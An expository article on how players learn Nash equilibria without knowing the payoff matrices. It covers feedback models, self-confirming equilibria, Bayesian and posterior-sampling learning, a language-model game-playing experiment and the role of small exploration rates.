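# How players learn a Nash equilibrium when the payoff matrices are unknown

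## The game, what each player sees, and what counts as learning it

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's payoff depends on everyone's choices. Its best-known solution is the Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for every player from which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Someone who knows the payoffs can in principle compute an equilibrium, but the players often do not know them. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband, 2020) gives the example of two political parties that fight a series of elections, unsure at first how much each message will help or hurt them with each group of voters. They can only campaign, look at the result and adjust.

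Researchers in economics, computer science and engineering have studied where such adjustment leads. Sometimes the players reach an equilibrium of the true game, the one they would have played had they known the payoffs (a *complete-information equilibrium*), and sometimes they settle on something weaker. The outcome depends largely on what they learn about the actions they rarely use. A player learns an action's payoff mainly by taking it, and a player who has settled on a strategy stops taking the actions outside it. Many learning rules therefore keep a small probability on every action. The total probability of such trials is the *exploration rate*, or λ, and much of the theory concerns how small λ can be, what players learn from the trials, and how much payoff they give up by making them.

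### Games, strategies and equilibrium

A *normal-form game* has a finite set of players, a finite set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. With two players the whole game fits into a table in which one picks the row and the other, at the same moment, the column. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, begin with two people who share a network. Each runs either software that slows down when the traffic jams (C) or a defective version that does not (D). The payoffs are delays in milliseconds with a minus sign, the row player's first:

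| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **D** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

The first number in each cell belongs to the row player's *payoff matrix* and the second to the column player's. D *strictly dominates* C because it gives a player a shorter delay whatever the other does. Both players therefore choose D and wait 3 milliseconds, although each would wait only 1 if both used correct programs, which makes this game a Prisoner's Dilemma.

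A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each player's strategy is a best reply to the others', and (D, D) is the only one here. Other games have several equilibria, or none at all as long as every player must fix on a single action (a *pure strategy*). A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and he judges it by its expected payoff. In the game known as the Battle of the Sexes, a wife (rows) and a husband (columns) want to go to the cinema together but prefer different films:

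| | Film 1 | Film 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Film 1** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Film 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The game has two pure equilibria, one with both players at film 1 and one with both at film 2. It also has a third, in which both players randomise. If the husband picks film 1 with probability p, the wife expects 2p from film 1 and 1 − p from film 2. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which happens at p = 1/3. By the same reasoning, she must pick film 1 with probability 2/3. Each then expects 2/3, less than either would get in a pure equilibrium. A player in a mixed equilibrium gains nothing by keeping to the exact probabilities, since every action he uses earns him the same. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

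In a *zero-sum game* one player's gain is the other's loss. Matching Pennies is the standard case. Each player shows a coin; the row player wins if the two match, the column player if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No pure strategy can be part of an equilibrium, because the loser would always want to switch. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that in a zero-sum game, the highest expected payoff the row player can guarantee himself equals the lowest to which the column player can hold him. This number is the *value* of the game, here 0, and it is the row player's expected payoff in every equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy therefore guarantees a player at least his equilibrium payoff on average, whatever the opponent does, which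 need not be true in other games.

Learning from noisy payoffs rarely produces an exact equilibrium, and theorists often settle for an *ε-equilibrium*, from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only his own strategy. The name suggests closeness to a true equilibrium, which the definition does not deliver. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
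| **Down** | 1 + ε/2, 1 | 500, 500 |

At (Up, Left) the row player could gain only ε/2 by switching actions, and the column player would lose by switching, so the pair is an ε-equilibrium. But Down dominates Up, and the column player's best reply to Down is Right, so the only Nash equilibrium is (Down, Right), where both players get 500.

### An example with random payoffs

A two-by-two game is enough to show most of the difficulties of learning. The row player chooses T or B, the column player L or R, and the cells hold *mean* payoffs:

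| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 0.5, 1 |

In each round, a player receives 0 or 1, drawn at random with that mean. A mean of 0.5 makes this a fair coin toss, and a mean of 0 or 1 makes the result certain.

The row player gets 1 from B and 0.5 from T against L, and 0.5 from B and 0 from T against R, so B dominates T. The column player gets 1 from R and 0 from L against B, so (B, R) is the only equilibrium, mixed strategies included. But (T, L) gives the players the same mean payoffs as (B, R), 0.5 and 1, so neither can tell the two apart from his average payoff. At (T, L), the column player is already playing his best reply to T, while the row player is giving up 0.5 a round and can find that out only by trying B.

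This game does not have the defect of the one with the 500s. In an ε-equilibrium the row player can put at most 2ε on T, because playing T instead of B lowers his expected payoff by 0.5. With ε = 0.01 that is at most 2 percent, and a similar calculation limits the column player to about 1 percent on L. The same arithmetic gives the loss from exploration. If both players intend (B, R) but each tries the other action with probability λ, the row player could gain λ/2 by stopping his trials and the column player could gain λ(1 − 2λ). At λ = 0.01 they are in an ε-equilibrium with ε just under 0.01.

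### What a player sees after each round

How much a player can learn depends on what comes back to him. Suppose the players have just chosen (T, L).

The most generous assumption is that each player sees a fresh noisy draw from every cell of the matrix, including the three cells that nobody played. His choice of action then doesn't affect what he learns, so he has no reason to explore. O'Donoghue and colleagues mention this case as a variant, along with milder versions in which a player sees every entry of the row or column that was played. A row player who sees all of column L learns what B would have earned against L, but nothing about R.

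Under *observed-action feedback*, a row player who plays T sees that the column player chose L and that his own payoff was, say, 1. He can record that 1 in the cell (T, L), and his average for each cell approaches the true mean as long as the players keep returning to it. O'Donoghue and colleagues mainly study this setting, which they call bandit feedback, after the problem of a gambler who chooses among several slot machines and sees only the payout of the one he plays. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) separates models in which each player learns the opponent's actual mixed strategy from models in which he sees only one action drawn from it and has to infer the probabilities from many rounds.

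Under *own-payoff feedback* the row player sees only the 1. He knows that he played T, but his average for T now blends two cells in proportions that the column player controls. If the column player happens to use L while the row player is playing T, and R while the row player is playing B, both actions average 0.5, and the dominated one looks as good as the dominant one. To compare his actions fairly, the row player has to try them while the opponent's behaviour stays the same.

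Own-payoff feedback goes by many names. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, call a learning rule that works under it "radically uncoupled". Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, uses "completely uncoupled" and "payoff-based", and notes that others speak of an "unknown game", since the player faces a black box and does not even know how many opponents he has. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe a player who knows only his set of actions and the payoffs he has received. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) uses "payoff based" differently, for rules that respond to a vector of payoffs, one for each action, rather than to the single payoff a player gets from playing.

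All these names build on *uncoupled*, a term Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) introduced in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. A rule is uncoupled if a player's adjustment does not depend on the other players' payoff functions, though it may depend on their strategies and on his own payoff function. Without this restriction the problem is trivial, because every player could compute the equilibrium and move steadily towards it, and play would converge from any starting point. But each player would need to know everyone's payoffs, and Hart and Mas-Colell remark that what the others do is much easier to observe than why they do it.

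The condition excludes very little in a zero-sum game, where a player who knows his own matrix also knows his opponent's, but it matters a great deal in other games. It is also less restrictive than starting without any payoff matrix, because Hart and Mas-Colell's players know their own payoff functions exactly, while a player without a matrix must first estimate it from the payoffs he receives.

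### Three things that learning a game can mean

"Learning the game" can mean coming to know the payoff matrix, playing an equilibrium in each round, or playing actions whose long-run frequencies match an equilibrium. Players can do any one of these without the others.

If two players of the example game choose their actions by tossing fair coins forever, and see each other's actions, they visit all four cells repeatedly and learn their matrices as precisely as they like. However, the column player averages only 0.5 a round, while the equilibrium would give him 1. Two players who happen to start at (B, R) and stay there play the equilibrium from the first round, but they know nothing about the other three cells and don't know that they have found an equilibrium. Foster and Young count this among the difficulties of their proof, because players who cannot see the opponent's payoffs may reach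 an equilibrium, fail to recognise it and leave it.

Matching the equilibrium's long-run frequencies is the weakest of these achievements, as Matching Pennies shows. If the row player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, tails while the column player keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, heads, then each shows heads half the time, all four combinations come up equally often, and the average payoff is 0, the value of the game. But neither player uses the equilibrium strategy in any round, because each follows a fixed sequence, and an opponent who noticed it could win every time.

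Frequencies can also mislead when each player's are viewed separately. If both players alternate heads and tails in step, each plays heads half the time, but the row player wins every round. Talebi therefore distinguishes the frequencies of joint actions from the frequencies of each player's own actions.

Foster and Young therefore require the strategies used in each period, not just the frequencies of play, to come close to equilibrium. They point out that in zero-sum games, *fictitious play*, a rule in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past frequencies, meets only the weaker standard for frequencies. Since any single action is pure, an observer has to apply the stronger standard to a player's choice probabilities, which one round of play does not reveal.

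### Regret and modes of convergence

A player who cannot compute an equilibrium can still ask whether he would have done better with some fixed action. His *external regret* after n rounds is

R(n) = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ),

where u is his payoff, aₜ his action in round t, bₜ the actions of the others, and both sums run over the n rounds. In the example game, let the column player alternate L and R for ten rounds while the row player sticks to T. On average the row player collects 2.5, and B would have brought him 7.5, so his regret is 5. The comparison holds the opponent's actions fixed, although a real opponent might have answered B differently.

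A player has *no regret* in the long run if R(n)/n falls to zero or below. In the four-round cycle of Matching Pennies, neither player has any regret at the end of a cycle, even though both play predictably. When the two alternate in step, the column player's regret grows by 1 a round, because always playing heads would have earned him 0 on average instead of −1. External regret differs from *Nash regret*, which compares a player's earnings in a zero-sum game with the value of the game.

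Theorems about learning also differ in the kind of convergence they prove. In *time-average convergence*, the frequencies of play over all rounds so far converge, either to a Nash equilibrium or only to a *correlated equilibrium*, a broader notion in which the players' actions may depend on a shared signal. In *period-by-period convergence*, the strategies used in round t converge as t grows. Hart and Mas-Colell study both in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*.

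Learning rules usually involve chance, so a convergence claim must specify the sense in which the strategies converge. They converge *in probability* if the chance that they are more than any given distance from the limit in round t shrinks to zero as t grows. They converge *almost surely* if, with probability one, the sequence of strategies converges to the limit. Suppose the players of the example game intend to play (B, R), but in each round t the row player switches to T for that round with probability 1/t, independently of the past. The probability that he plays T goes to zero, so play converges to (B, R) in probability. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, and because the switches are independent, this implies that with probability one he plays T infinitely often, so play does not converge almost surely. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the sum is finite, so with probability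 one there is a last switch and play converges almost surely. The time average is nearly the same in both cases, since even at 1/t the expected number of switches in the first million rounds is only about 14.

If the trials count as part of a player's behaviour, a rule with a constant exploration rate cannot reach (B, R) exactly, but it can get close. Foster and Young's main theorem is therefore that at all sufficiently late times the players' behaviour is an ε-equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε. To obtain convergence in probability to the Nash equilibria themselves, they let the rule's parameters, including the exploration rate, change slowly during play.

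## How play settles on a wrong equilibrium when actions go untried

A single false belief can keep the players of the example game at (T, L). Suppose the row player sees both actions and his own payoff after each round, and has learned that T pays 0.5 on average against L. He has never tried B against L. He thinks B would either always pay 0 or always pay 1, and gives the first possibility an 80 percent chance, so he expects 0.2 from B and plays T. The column player is already playing his best reply, so he stays at L.

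Play at (T, L) gives the row player no evidence about his mistaken belief about B. Each round he sees one more coin toss for T, whose odds don't depend on B's payoff. After a thousand rounds he knows the mean of T to within about three percentage points, but he still expects 0.2 from B, whose actual payoff is 1. Trying B once would have corrected him. Economists call this *incomplete learning*. The data come only from the actions people take, so a wrong belief about an untried action can last forever.

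The row player can reasonably avoid B, given what he believes. Trying it once lowers his expected payoff in that round by 0.3, with a 20 percent chance of finding an action that gives him 0.5 more per round. If he values each round's payoff at δ times that of the round before, the expected future gain is 0.1 × δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 0.3 only if δ is above 0.75. This assumes that the column player keeps playing L. Once the column player expects B, he will want to switch to R, and B will then give the row player 0.5, no more than he had at the start. So an impatient row player never tries B, and a patient one may not either if he foresees the switch.

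Play gets stuck here because the row player doesn't know his own payoffs. If he knew them, he would see the column player choose L, look up B's payoff against L and switch to B. In their survey *Learning and Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) accordingly write that players need not experiment in simultaneous-move games where they observe actions and know their own payoffs. In such games, each player can learn about the opponent without experimenting, because he sees the opponent's action whatever he plays himself.

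### Self-confirming equilibrium

Theorists first studied this kind of trap in games where players move in turn and the false beliefs concern other people's behaviour. Levine and Fudenberg define a *self-confirming equilibrium* in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993) as one where each player's strategy is a best reply to his beliefs about the others' play, and those beliefs are correct along the path that play takes. Beliefs about play off that path may be wrong, and no player ever sees anything that contradicts them. Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps studied the same idea in *Learning in extensive-form games I. Self-confirming equilibria* (1995).

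Suppose two neighbours have a dispute, and each gets 1 if neither goes to court. First one and then the other has a chance to go to court, before a judge who does not know which of them brought the case. The winner gets 3 and the loser 0. If each neighbour believes that the judge would favour the other, both stay out of court, the judge never rules, and neither neighbour gets any evidence about whether their belief is correct. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium both neighbours would have the same, correct belief about the judge. If the judge favours the first neighbour with probability p, the first stays out of court only if 3p ≤ 1 and the second only if 3(1 − p) ≤ 1, and no p satisfies both conditions.

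In a normal-form game with observed actions, a player sees how the others play but may never learn some of his own payoffs. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (2002), in *Learning to Play Bayesian Games*, extended self-confirming equilibrium to cover this case. They add a move by "Nature", the game theorist's name for chance, which affects the payoffs. Each player has beliefs about Nature's move and his opponents' strategies. Every action he uses must be a best reply to these beliefs, and together they must predict exactly the distribution of what he observes. An unknown payoff matrix is then a choice that Nature made once, before the first round. At (T, L) the row player's belief about that choice predicts the coin tosses he sees, so (T, L) is a self-confirming equilibrium of the example game although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

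Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with a game between one player and Nature. Staying out yields 0, while going in yields 2 in the good state of the world and −1 in the bad state. Under the true probabilities, going in is better on average. A player who thinks the bad state has a probability above 2/3 stays out, so he never learns that he is wrong. In a large population, some people can go in forever while others stay out forever, each group keeping its own belief. But no individual can keep mixing the two while holding a false belief, because going in with any positive probability teaches him its average payoff.

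The room for error depends on the feedback players get. Dekel and colleagues show that only Nash equilibria are self-confirming when players know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. The same holds when players see their payoffs and no two combinations of actions and states give the same payoff, because a single payoff then reveals both the actions and the state. The example game doesn't meet this second condition, because the matrix in which B gives 0 against L and the one in which it gives 1 have the same payoffs at (T, L).

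Players who see only their own payoffs can go wrong in a further way. In another of the paper's examples, two players each choose A or B and always receive the same payoff. Each round, nature draws the "match" state with probability 1/10 and the "differ" state with probability 9/10. In the match state, both get 1 if both chose A. In the differ state, both get 1 if they chose different actions. Otherwise both get 0. If both players always choose A, each gets 1 in a tenth of the rounds, but either player could get 1 in nine tenths of the rounds if he alone switched to B.

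Yet each player can explain his low payoffs. He believes that the match state occurs nine times in ten and that his opponent is choosing B. If so, A would earn a payoff only in the differ state, one round in ten, and B would never earn one. Both beliefs are wrong, but the errors cancel, so he correctly predicts how often A earns a payoff. If he could see that his opponent was playing A, he would have to abandon this explanation.

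### Learning the payoffs and the strategies together

Self-confirming equilibrium describes where learning may settle but not whether it does. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2022) study the learning process itself in *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*. Their players choose from a continuous range of strategies, such as quantities to produce, and the payoffs depend on an unknown parameter with a finite number of candidate values. A public platform, like a navigation app that pools its users' travel times, keeps a probability for each candidate and announces these probabilities to everyone.

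Belief updates then alternate with strategy updates. After the players have acted and received noisy payoffs, the platform applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's probability by the likelihood of the observed payoffs under that candidate and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The players then adjust their strategies to the new belief, for instance by choosing a best reply to what the others last did. Wu and colleagues allow any adjustment rule that satisfies some regularity conditions and would converge to an equilibrium if the belief stopped changing. The convergence requirement is restrictive, since best replies and similar rules do not converge in every game even when everybody knows the payoffs.

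Under these assumptions, beliefs and strategies converge with probability one to a *fixed point*, a pair that further learning leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, the strategies are an equilibrium of the game *as the players believe it to be*, and every candidate parameter that still has positive probability predicts the same payoff distribution at those strategies as the true parameter. If a candidate predicts a different distribution there, its probability falls to zero exponentially fast.

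The proof uses a property of Bayes' rule. Averaged over the possible payoffs, the ratio of a false candidate's probability to the true one's has the same value after the next update as it has now. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and a martingale that cannot fall below zero converges. Beliefs therefore converge even while the strategies that generate the data are still changing. Wu and colleagues then compare actual play with a hypothetical version in which the players already hold the limiting belief, and show that the gap between the two shrinks to zero.

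The true parameter together with a true equilibrium is always a fixed point, but others may exist. Wu and colleagues prove that there are no others exactly when, for every belief other than certainty of the truth and every equilibrium under that belief, at least one candidate parameter that the players still consider possible predicts the wrong payoffs at that equilibrium. Play then reaches a complete-information equilibrium from any starting point, whereas if the condition fails, the outcome depends on where the players begin. The condition fails in the example game, where a belief that puts 80 percent probability on "B pays 0 against L" makes (T, L) an equilibrium and both candidates fit the payoffs there.

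In the main illustration, two firms each choose how much to produce, a setting economists call Cournot competition. Production costs nothing. The average price is either 2 − Q or 4 − 3Q, where Q is total output, and the first formula is the true one. If the firms give each formula a probability of one half, they expect a price of 3 − 2Q. A firm whose rival produces r then maximises its expected profit, q(3 − 2q − 2r), by producing q = (3 − 2r)/4. When both firms do this, each produces 0.5, so total output is 1 and both formulas give an average price of 1. Every price the firms observe is equally likely under either formula, so their belief stays at one half and each keeps producing 0.5.

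Under the true formula, a firm whose rival stays at 0.5 would do better to produce 0.75, earning 0.5625 instead of 0.5. Neither firm does so, because each fears that the other formula may be true, in which case the price would fall three times as fast. In the true equilibrium each firm produces 2/3, the price is 2/3, and each earns 4/9, or about 0.44, so the mistake raises both firms' profits. Their total output of 1 is exactly what a monopolist would choose in this market. They therefore earn the profits of a cartel without any agreement, while their customers pay a price of 1 instead of 2/3.

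Firms whose belief is only near one half can also be slow to learn the true formula. If they put 60 percent on it, the equilibrium under that belief has a total output of about 1.04, where the two formulas predict average prices of 0.96 and 0.89. The firms can tell these apart given enough rounds, but noise will hide the difference for some time, and the closer their belief is to one half, the less they learn from each price. Wu and colleagues point out that small random changes in output around 0.5 would expose the true formula.

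Players can reach the true equilibrium even if their beliefs stay unsettled. In a zero-sum game from the same paper, two candidates give identical payoffs everywhere near the equilibrium and differ only far from it, so the players never find out which is true but still play the true equilibrium. In a third example, the unknown number raises or lowers the return on an investment by the same amount whatever the players invest, so every round is informative and the only fixed point is the true one.

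Each of these examples has a formula that connects the payoffs of different strategies. A firm that produces 0.6 learns something about the profit from producing 0.7, because the same price formula applies to both. A payoff matrix in a normal-form game has no such formula unless the players assume one. If the row player regards the cells as unrelated, he learns nothing about his payoff at (B, L) from a million observations of (T, L).

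### Bayesian players who forecast each other

In an earlier model, from *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), players use Bayes' rule to learn about one another. Each player knows his own payoff matrix and begins with beliefs about how his opponents would act after every possible history of the repeated game. He chooses the strategy that maximises his long-run payoff given those beliefs. The working-paper version requires the beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies his opponents have actually chosen. Under this condition, the players come to predict future play accurately and end up playing a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

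A grain of truth limits the number of rounds in which a player can forecast badly. If he initially gives the opponent's real strategy a probability of 1 percent, then the probability he gives to the actual course of play is always at least a hundredth of its true probability. It follows from a standard calculation that, on average, his forecast for the next round can be off by more than ten percentage points in at most about 230 rounds, however long the game lasts.

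Kalai and Lehrer's players reach an equilibrium of the repeated game, and such equilibria allow much more behavior than those of the one-round game. Patient players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, can cooperate in equilibrium because each expects the other to punish a defection. The theorem also doesn't ensure that play leaves (T, L) in the example game, where the row player already forecasts his opponent perfectly but is wrong about his own payoffs.

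Kalai and Lehrer allow players not to know their opponents' payoffs, but it is then hard to explain why players' beliefs would contain a grain of truth, meaning some weight on the opponents' real strategies. Suppose two players in Matching Pennies care only about the current round and neither randomises. If each gives some weight to the other's real strategy, both will in time predict the next coin almost with certainty. The row player will then choose the same side as the column player, and the column player the opposite side from the row player, which is impossible. At least one of them must therefore randomise, but a player is willing to do that only when his forecast makes him exactly indifferent between the two sides. Even a slight change in the opponent's payoffs changes the probabilities that keep the opponent indifferent, so a player who doesn't know those payoffs has nothing to guide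 him to the right mixture.

John Nachbar proved general theorems about this tension in 1997 and 2005. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) summarises them as showing that players often cannot both keep a grain of truth and respond optimally after every possible history, because the strategies they can learn do not overlap with those that are optimal for them.

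One way to supply the grain of truth is to assume that the players begin in an equilibrium of a larger game that includes their uncertainty about each other's payoffs. The working-paper version has a corollary that such players eventually play as if they had known the payoffs all along. James Jordan's work on Bayesian learning in the early 1990s starts from a similar assumption. Dekel and colleagues observe that his players share a common prior and play an equilibrium of the whole repeated interaction from the beginning. Fudenberg and Levine reject this assumption as an explanation of how people come to play an equilibrium, since it derives one equilibrium from another that is harder to reach. Without the assumption, nothing guarantees that the players' initial beliefs fit each other.

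### Language-model agents with unknown payoffs

Kang's paper addresses both difficulties, unknown payoffs and incompatible beliefs, for agents built on large language models, the AI systems that generate text. It has a theoretical part and an experiment.

In the theory, every agent sees all actions but only its own noisy payoff. It knows what kind of noise to expect but not its own mean payoffs. Each agent starts with finite lists of possible opponent strategies and possible payoff matrices for itself, which must include the true strategy and the true matrix. To choose its next move, it draws one strategy and one matrix at random, according to the probabilities it currently assigns them, and works out the best plan for that pair. Kang argues that this *posterior sampling* describes language models better than exact maximisation does, because their choices involve randomness.

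To avoid Nachbar's contradiction, Kang requires good forecasts only along the path play actually takes, an idea from Thomas Norman (2022), and excludes a class of games. In an excluded game, every player who committed to one action would get less, when his opponents replied optimally, than the lowest payoff they could otherwise hold him to. Matching Pennies is excluded because a player known to show heads loses 1, while his opponent can normally hold him only to 0.

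Kang then bounds an agent's loss from acting on random draws. Let α be the probability the agent still gives to opponent strategies that differ from the true one in a way that matters for its decisions, and let δ be the corresponding probability for its own payoff matrices. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the plan it picks falls short of the best available by at most 2α + 4δ. If α and δ shrink to zero and the agents carry out the plans they pick, play eventually comes close to an ε-equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game.

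The assumption that δ shrinks to zero assumes, without proving, that learning is complete wherever the missing payoff matters. Kang treats two matrices as equivalent only if they give every possible plan the same value against the opponent strategies on the list, including plans that depart from current play. In the example game, "B pays 0 against L" and "B pays 1 against L" are not equivalent, so under this assumption the row player must find out which is true.

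Posterior sampling makes the assumption easier to meet. A row player who maximises against his average belief never tries B, but one who draws a matrix at random from his beliefs has a 20 percent chance in each round of drawing "B pays 1", in which case he plays B and learns the truth at once. If the column player keeps to L, the chance that the row player has still not tried B after ten rounds is about 11 percent. Posterior sampling therefore leads the player to experiment, though less as he becomes sure of his payoffs.

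Kang had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small openly available model, play each other in five games: the Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma, a pricing game about promotions ("Promo"), a game between a helper and a recipient who may shirk ("Samaritan"), and a game between a seller who chooses the quality of a good and a buyer who may refuse it ("Lemons"). Each match lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after every round. Kang ran 20 matches per condition.

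In the version with unknown payoffs, the agents saw each other's actions, and saw their own payoffs with normally distributed noise. For each cell of the payoff matrix, the sampling agent considered nine possible values for the mean payoff, centred on the true mean and spaced half a standard deviation of the noise apart. In the prompt, Kang also described one cooperative pattern of play for each game and told the agents to expect strongly that the opponent might follow it.

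Kang compared the sampling agent with a model that chose an action directly, its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and with one that first predicted the opponent's next action and then replied to it. One measure was how often, in rounds 190 to 200, the players' joint action belonged either to an equilibrium of the one-round game or to the cooperative pattern. The stricter measure counted only the cooperative pattern. The results with unknown payoffs, in percent, were:

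| Game | Any equilibrium: direct | predict first | sampling | Cooperative pattern: direct | predict first | sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 78.6 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 15.0 | 72.7 |
| Promo | 100 | 70.9 | 100 | 0 | 3.6 | 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 69.1 | 60.0 | 90.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 79.1 |
| Lemons | 94.5 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 75.0 |

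The first measure is lenient. In each of the four games with two actions per player, two of the four cells count as a success, so agents choosing at random would score about 50 percent. The 60 and 69.1 percent in Samaritan are not much better. The stricter measure separates the methods clearly. The sampling agents still did worse than they had with a known matrix, where they followed the cooperative pattern in 99.5 to 100 percent of these rounds.

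The agents also had an easier task than a player who starts with no idea of his payoffs. They knew which pattern to aim for, and the sampling agent's list of matrices always included the true one, with every matrix on the list within two standard deviations of it in every cell. Kang describes the aim as learning the payoffs that matter on the path of play, "not global recovery of the full payoff matrix", and notes that an agent need not learn every off-path entry of its own matrix. The score doesn't measure that knowledge either, so an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can cooperate through all eleven rounds and get full marks without knowing its payoff from defecting.

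## Why a small probability on every action is enough

The row player stays at (T, L) only because he never tries B while the column player plays L. Suppose instead that in every round each player takes his intended action with probability 1 − λ and otherwise picks one of his m actions uniformly at random. The random pick may be the intended action, so a player with two actions departs from it with probability λ/2. Every action then has a probability of at least λ/m. If two players with m actions each draw independently, every cell comes up with probability at least λ²/m² in every round, whatever the players intend. Over a long enough game, each cell comes up often enough for players who see each other's actions to learn their matrices to any precision they like.

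This holds for any λ above zero, but some cells can take a very long time to come up. With ten actions per player and λ = 0.01, the least likely cell comes up about once in a million rounds. A small λ is workable because players can usually check an equilibrium without observing the rarest cells.

### How long a cell takes to fill

Let the players of the example game intend (T, L) with λ = 0.1, so that each plays his other action 5 percent of the time. *Hoeffding's inequality* tells them how many samples of a cell they need: the average of n independent payoffs between 0 and 1 misses their mean by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). For ε = 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of error, n must be at least ln 40/0.02, or about 185. Dividing 185 by a cell's probability gives the approximate number of rounds it takes:

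| Cell | Probability per round | Expected count in 10,000 rounds | Rounds for 185 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T, L) | 0.9025 | 9,025 | 205 |
| (B, L) | 0.0475 | 475 | 3,900 |
| (T, R) | 0.0475 | 475 | 3,900 |
| (B, R) | 0.0025 | 25 | 74,000 |

The row player needs to estimate his payoff at (B, L) to learn that B beats T against L, but the estimate can be off by more than 0.1. The two actions' payoffs differ by 0.5, so he ranks them correctly as long as each average is off by less than 0.25. About 30 samples of B are enough, and he collects them in roughly 630 rounds. If the payoffs differed by only 0.05, he would need a hundred times as many samples, which would take about 62,000 rounds.

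### Departures by one player and by two

The cells (B, L) and (T, R) are *unilateral deviations* from (T, L), because only one player has left the intended profile. Each has a probability roughly proportional to λ. The cell (B, R) occurs only when both players make a trial in the same round, and its probability is proportional to λ². If the players lower λ from 0.1 to 0.01, the wait for 185 samples of (B, L) grows about tenfold, to 37,000 rounds, while the wait for 185 samples of (B, R) grows a hundredfold, to 7.4 million.

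A Nash equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone, so to check a pure profile, players need payoffs only for that profile and its unilateral deviations. In a two-player game with ten actions each, that is 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 of the 100 cells. With ten players who have two actions each, it is 11 of 1,024. At λ = 0.1, the cell in which all ten players deviate at once comes up about once in ten trillion rounds, but players don't need it for the check.

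Players need to know more cells when the equilibrium is mixed. If each player of the ten-by-ten game randomises between two actions, the row player must know how all ten of his actions do against the column player's two, and the column player must know how all ten of his do against the row player's two. Together they need 36 different cells. In each of these, at least one player is using an action from his equilibrium mixture, so none requires both players to make a trial in the same round.

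A cell that is a joint deviation now may become a unilateral one later. At (T, L), the row player learns that B is better and moves there. The players now intend (B, L), so (B, R) is one deviation away and the column player needs about 3,900 rounds to measure it to within 0.1. The two steps take about 7,800 rounds, compared with 74,000 if the players stay at (T, L) until random joint deviations have sampled (B, R) enough times.

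Each player learns from trials which way to move, but these moves may never converge. In Matching Pennies, players who relied only on accurate payoff estimates would cycle through the four cells forever, so they also need an adjustment rule that converges.

Unilateral trials also don't reveal a better equilibrium. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A, 10 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. At (A, A), a player who tries B alone gets 0. Both correctly conclude that (A, A) is an equilibrium, but they would discover the payoff of 10 only if they tried B at the same time.

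The players must also draw their trials independently. If both players of the example game always switched actions in the same rounds, they would only visit (T, L) and (B, R), and the row player's two actions would both average 0.5. The trials in Foster and Young's learning rule are therefore independent across periods and players.

Under own-payoff feedback, a player can't tell whether someone else made a trial in the same round. Because players explore independently, such overlaps are rare, but only if λ is small. With ten players, two actions each and λ = 0.1, the other nine all keep to their intended actions in 63 percent of rounds, so other players' trials disturb more than a third of a player's own. At λ = 0.01, the share falls to about 4 percent. A lower exploration rate therefore makes each trial a more reliable comparison, though trials become less frequent.

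### Why nearby strategies are enough

Wu and colleagues call random trials near the current strategy *local exploration*. In a finite game, "local" means close in terms of probabilities. A mixed strategy with 99 percent on T and 1 percent on B is close to pure T in this sense, but a player who uses it still plays B, a completely different action, in one round out of a hundred on average.

This works because a player's expected payoff is linear in his own probabilities. Let x be his current mixture, y the others' behaviour, u(a, y) his expected payoff from action a, and U(x, y) his expected payoff from the mixture. If he moves a share λ of his probability to a, he gets

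U((1 − λ)x + λa, y) = U(x, y) + λ[u(a, y) − U(x, y)].

The term in brackets does not depend on λ, so the gain from shifting probability to an action is proportional to the size of the shift. Against L, the row player raises his expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.505 by moving 1 percent of T's probability to B, and to 1 by moving all of it. If no small shift raises a player's payoff, no large one does either. A profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by slightly changing his own probabilities.

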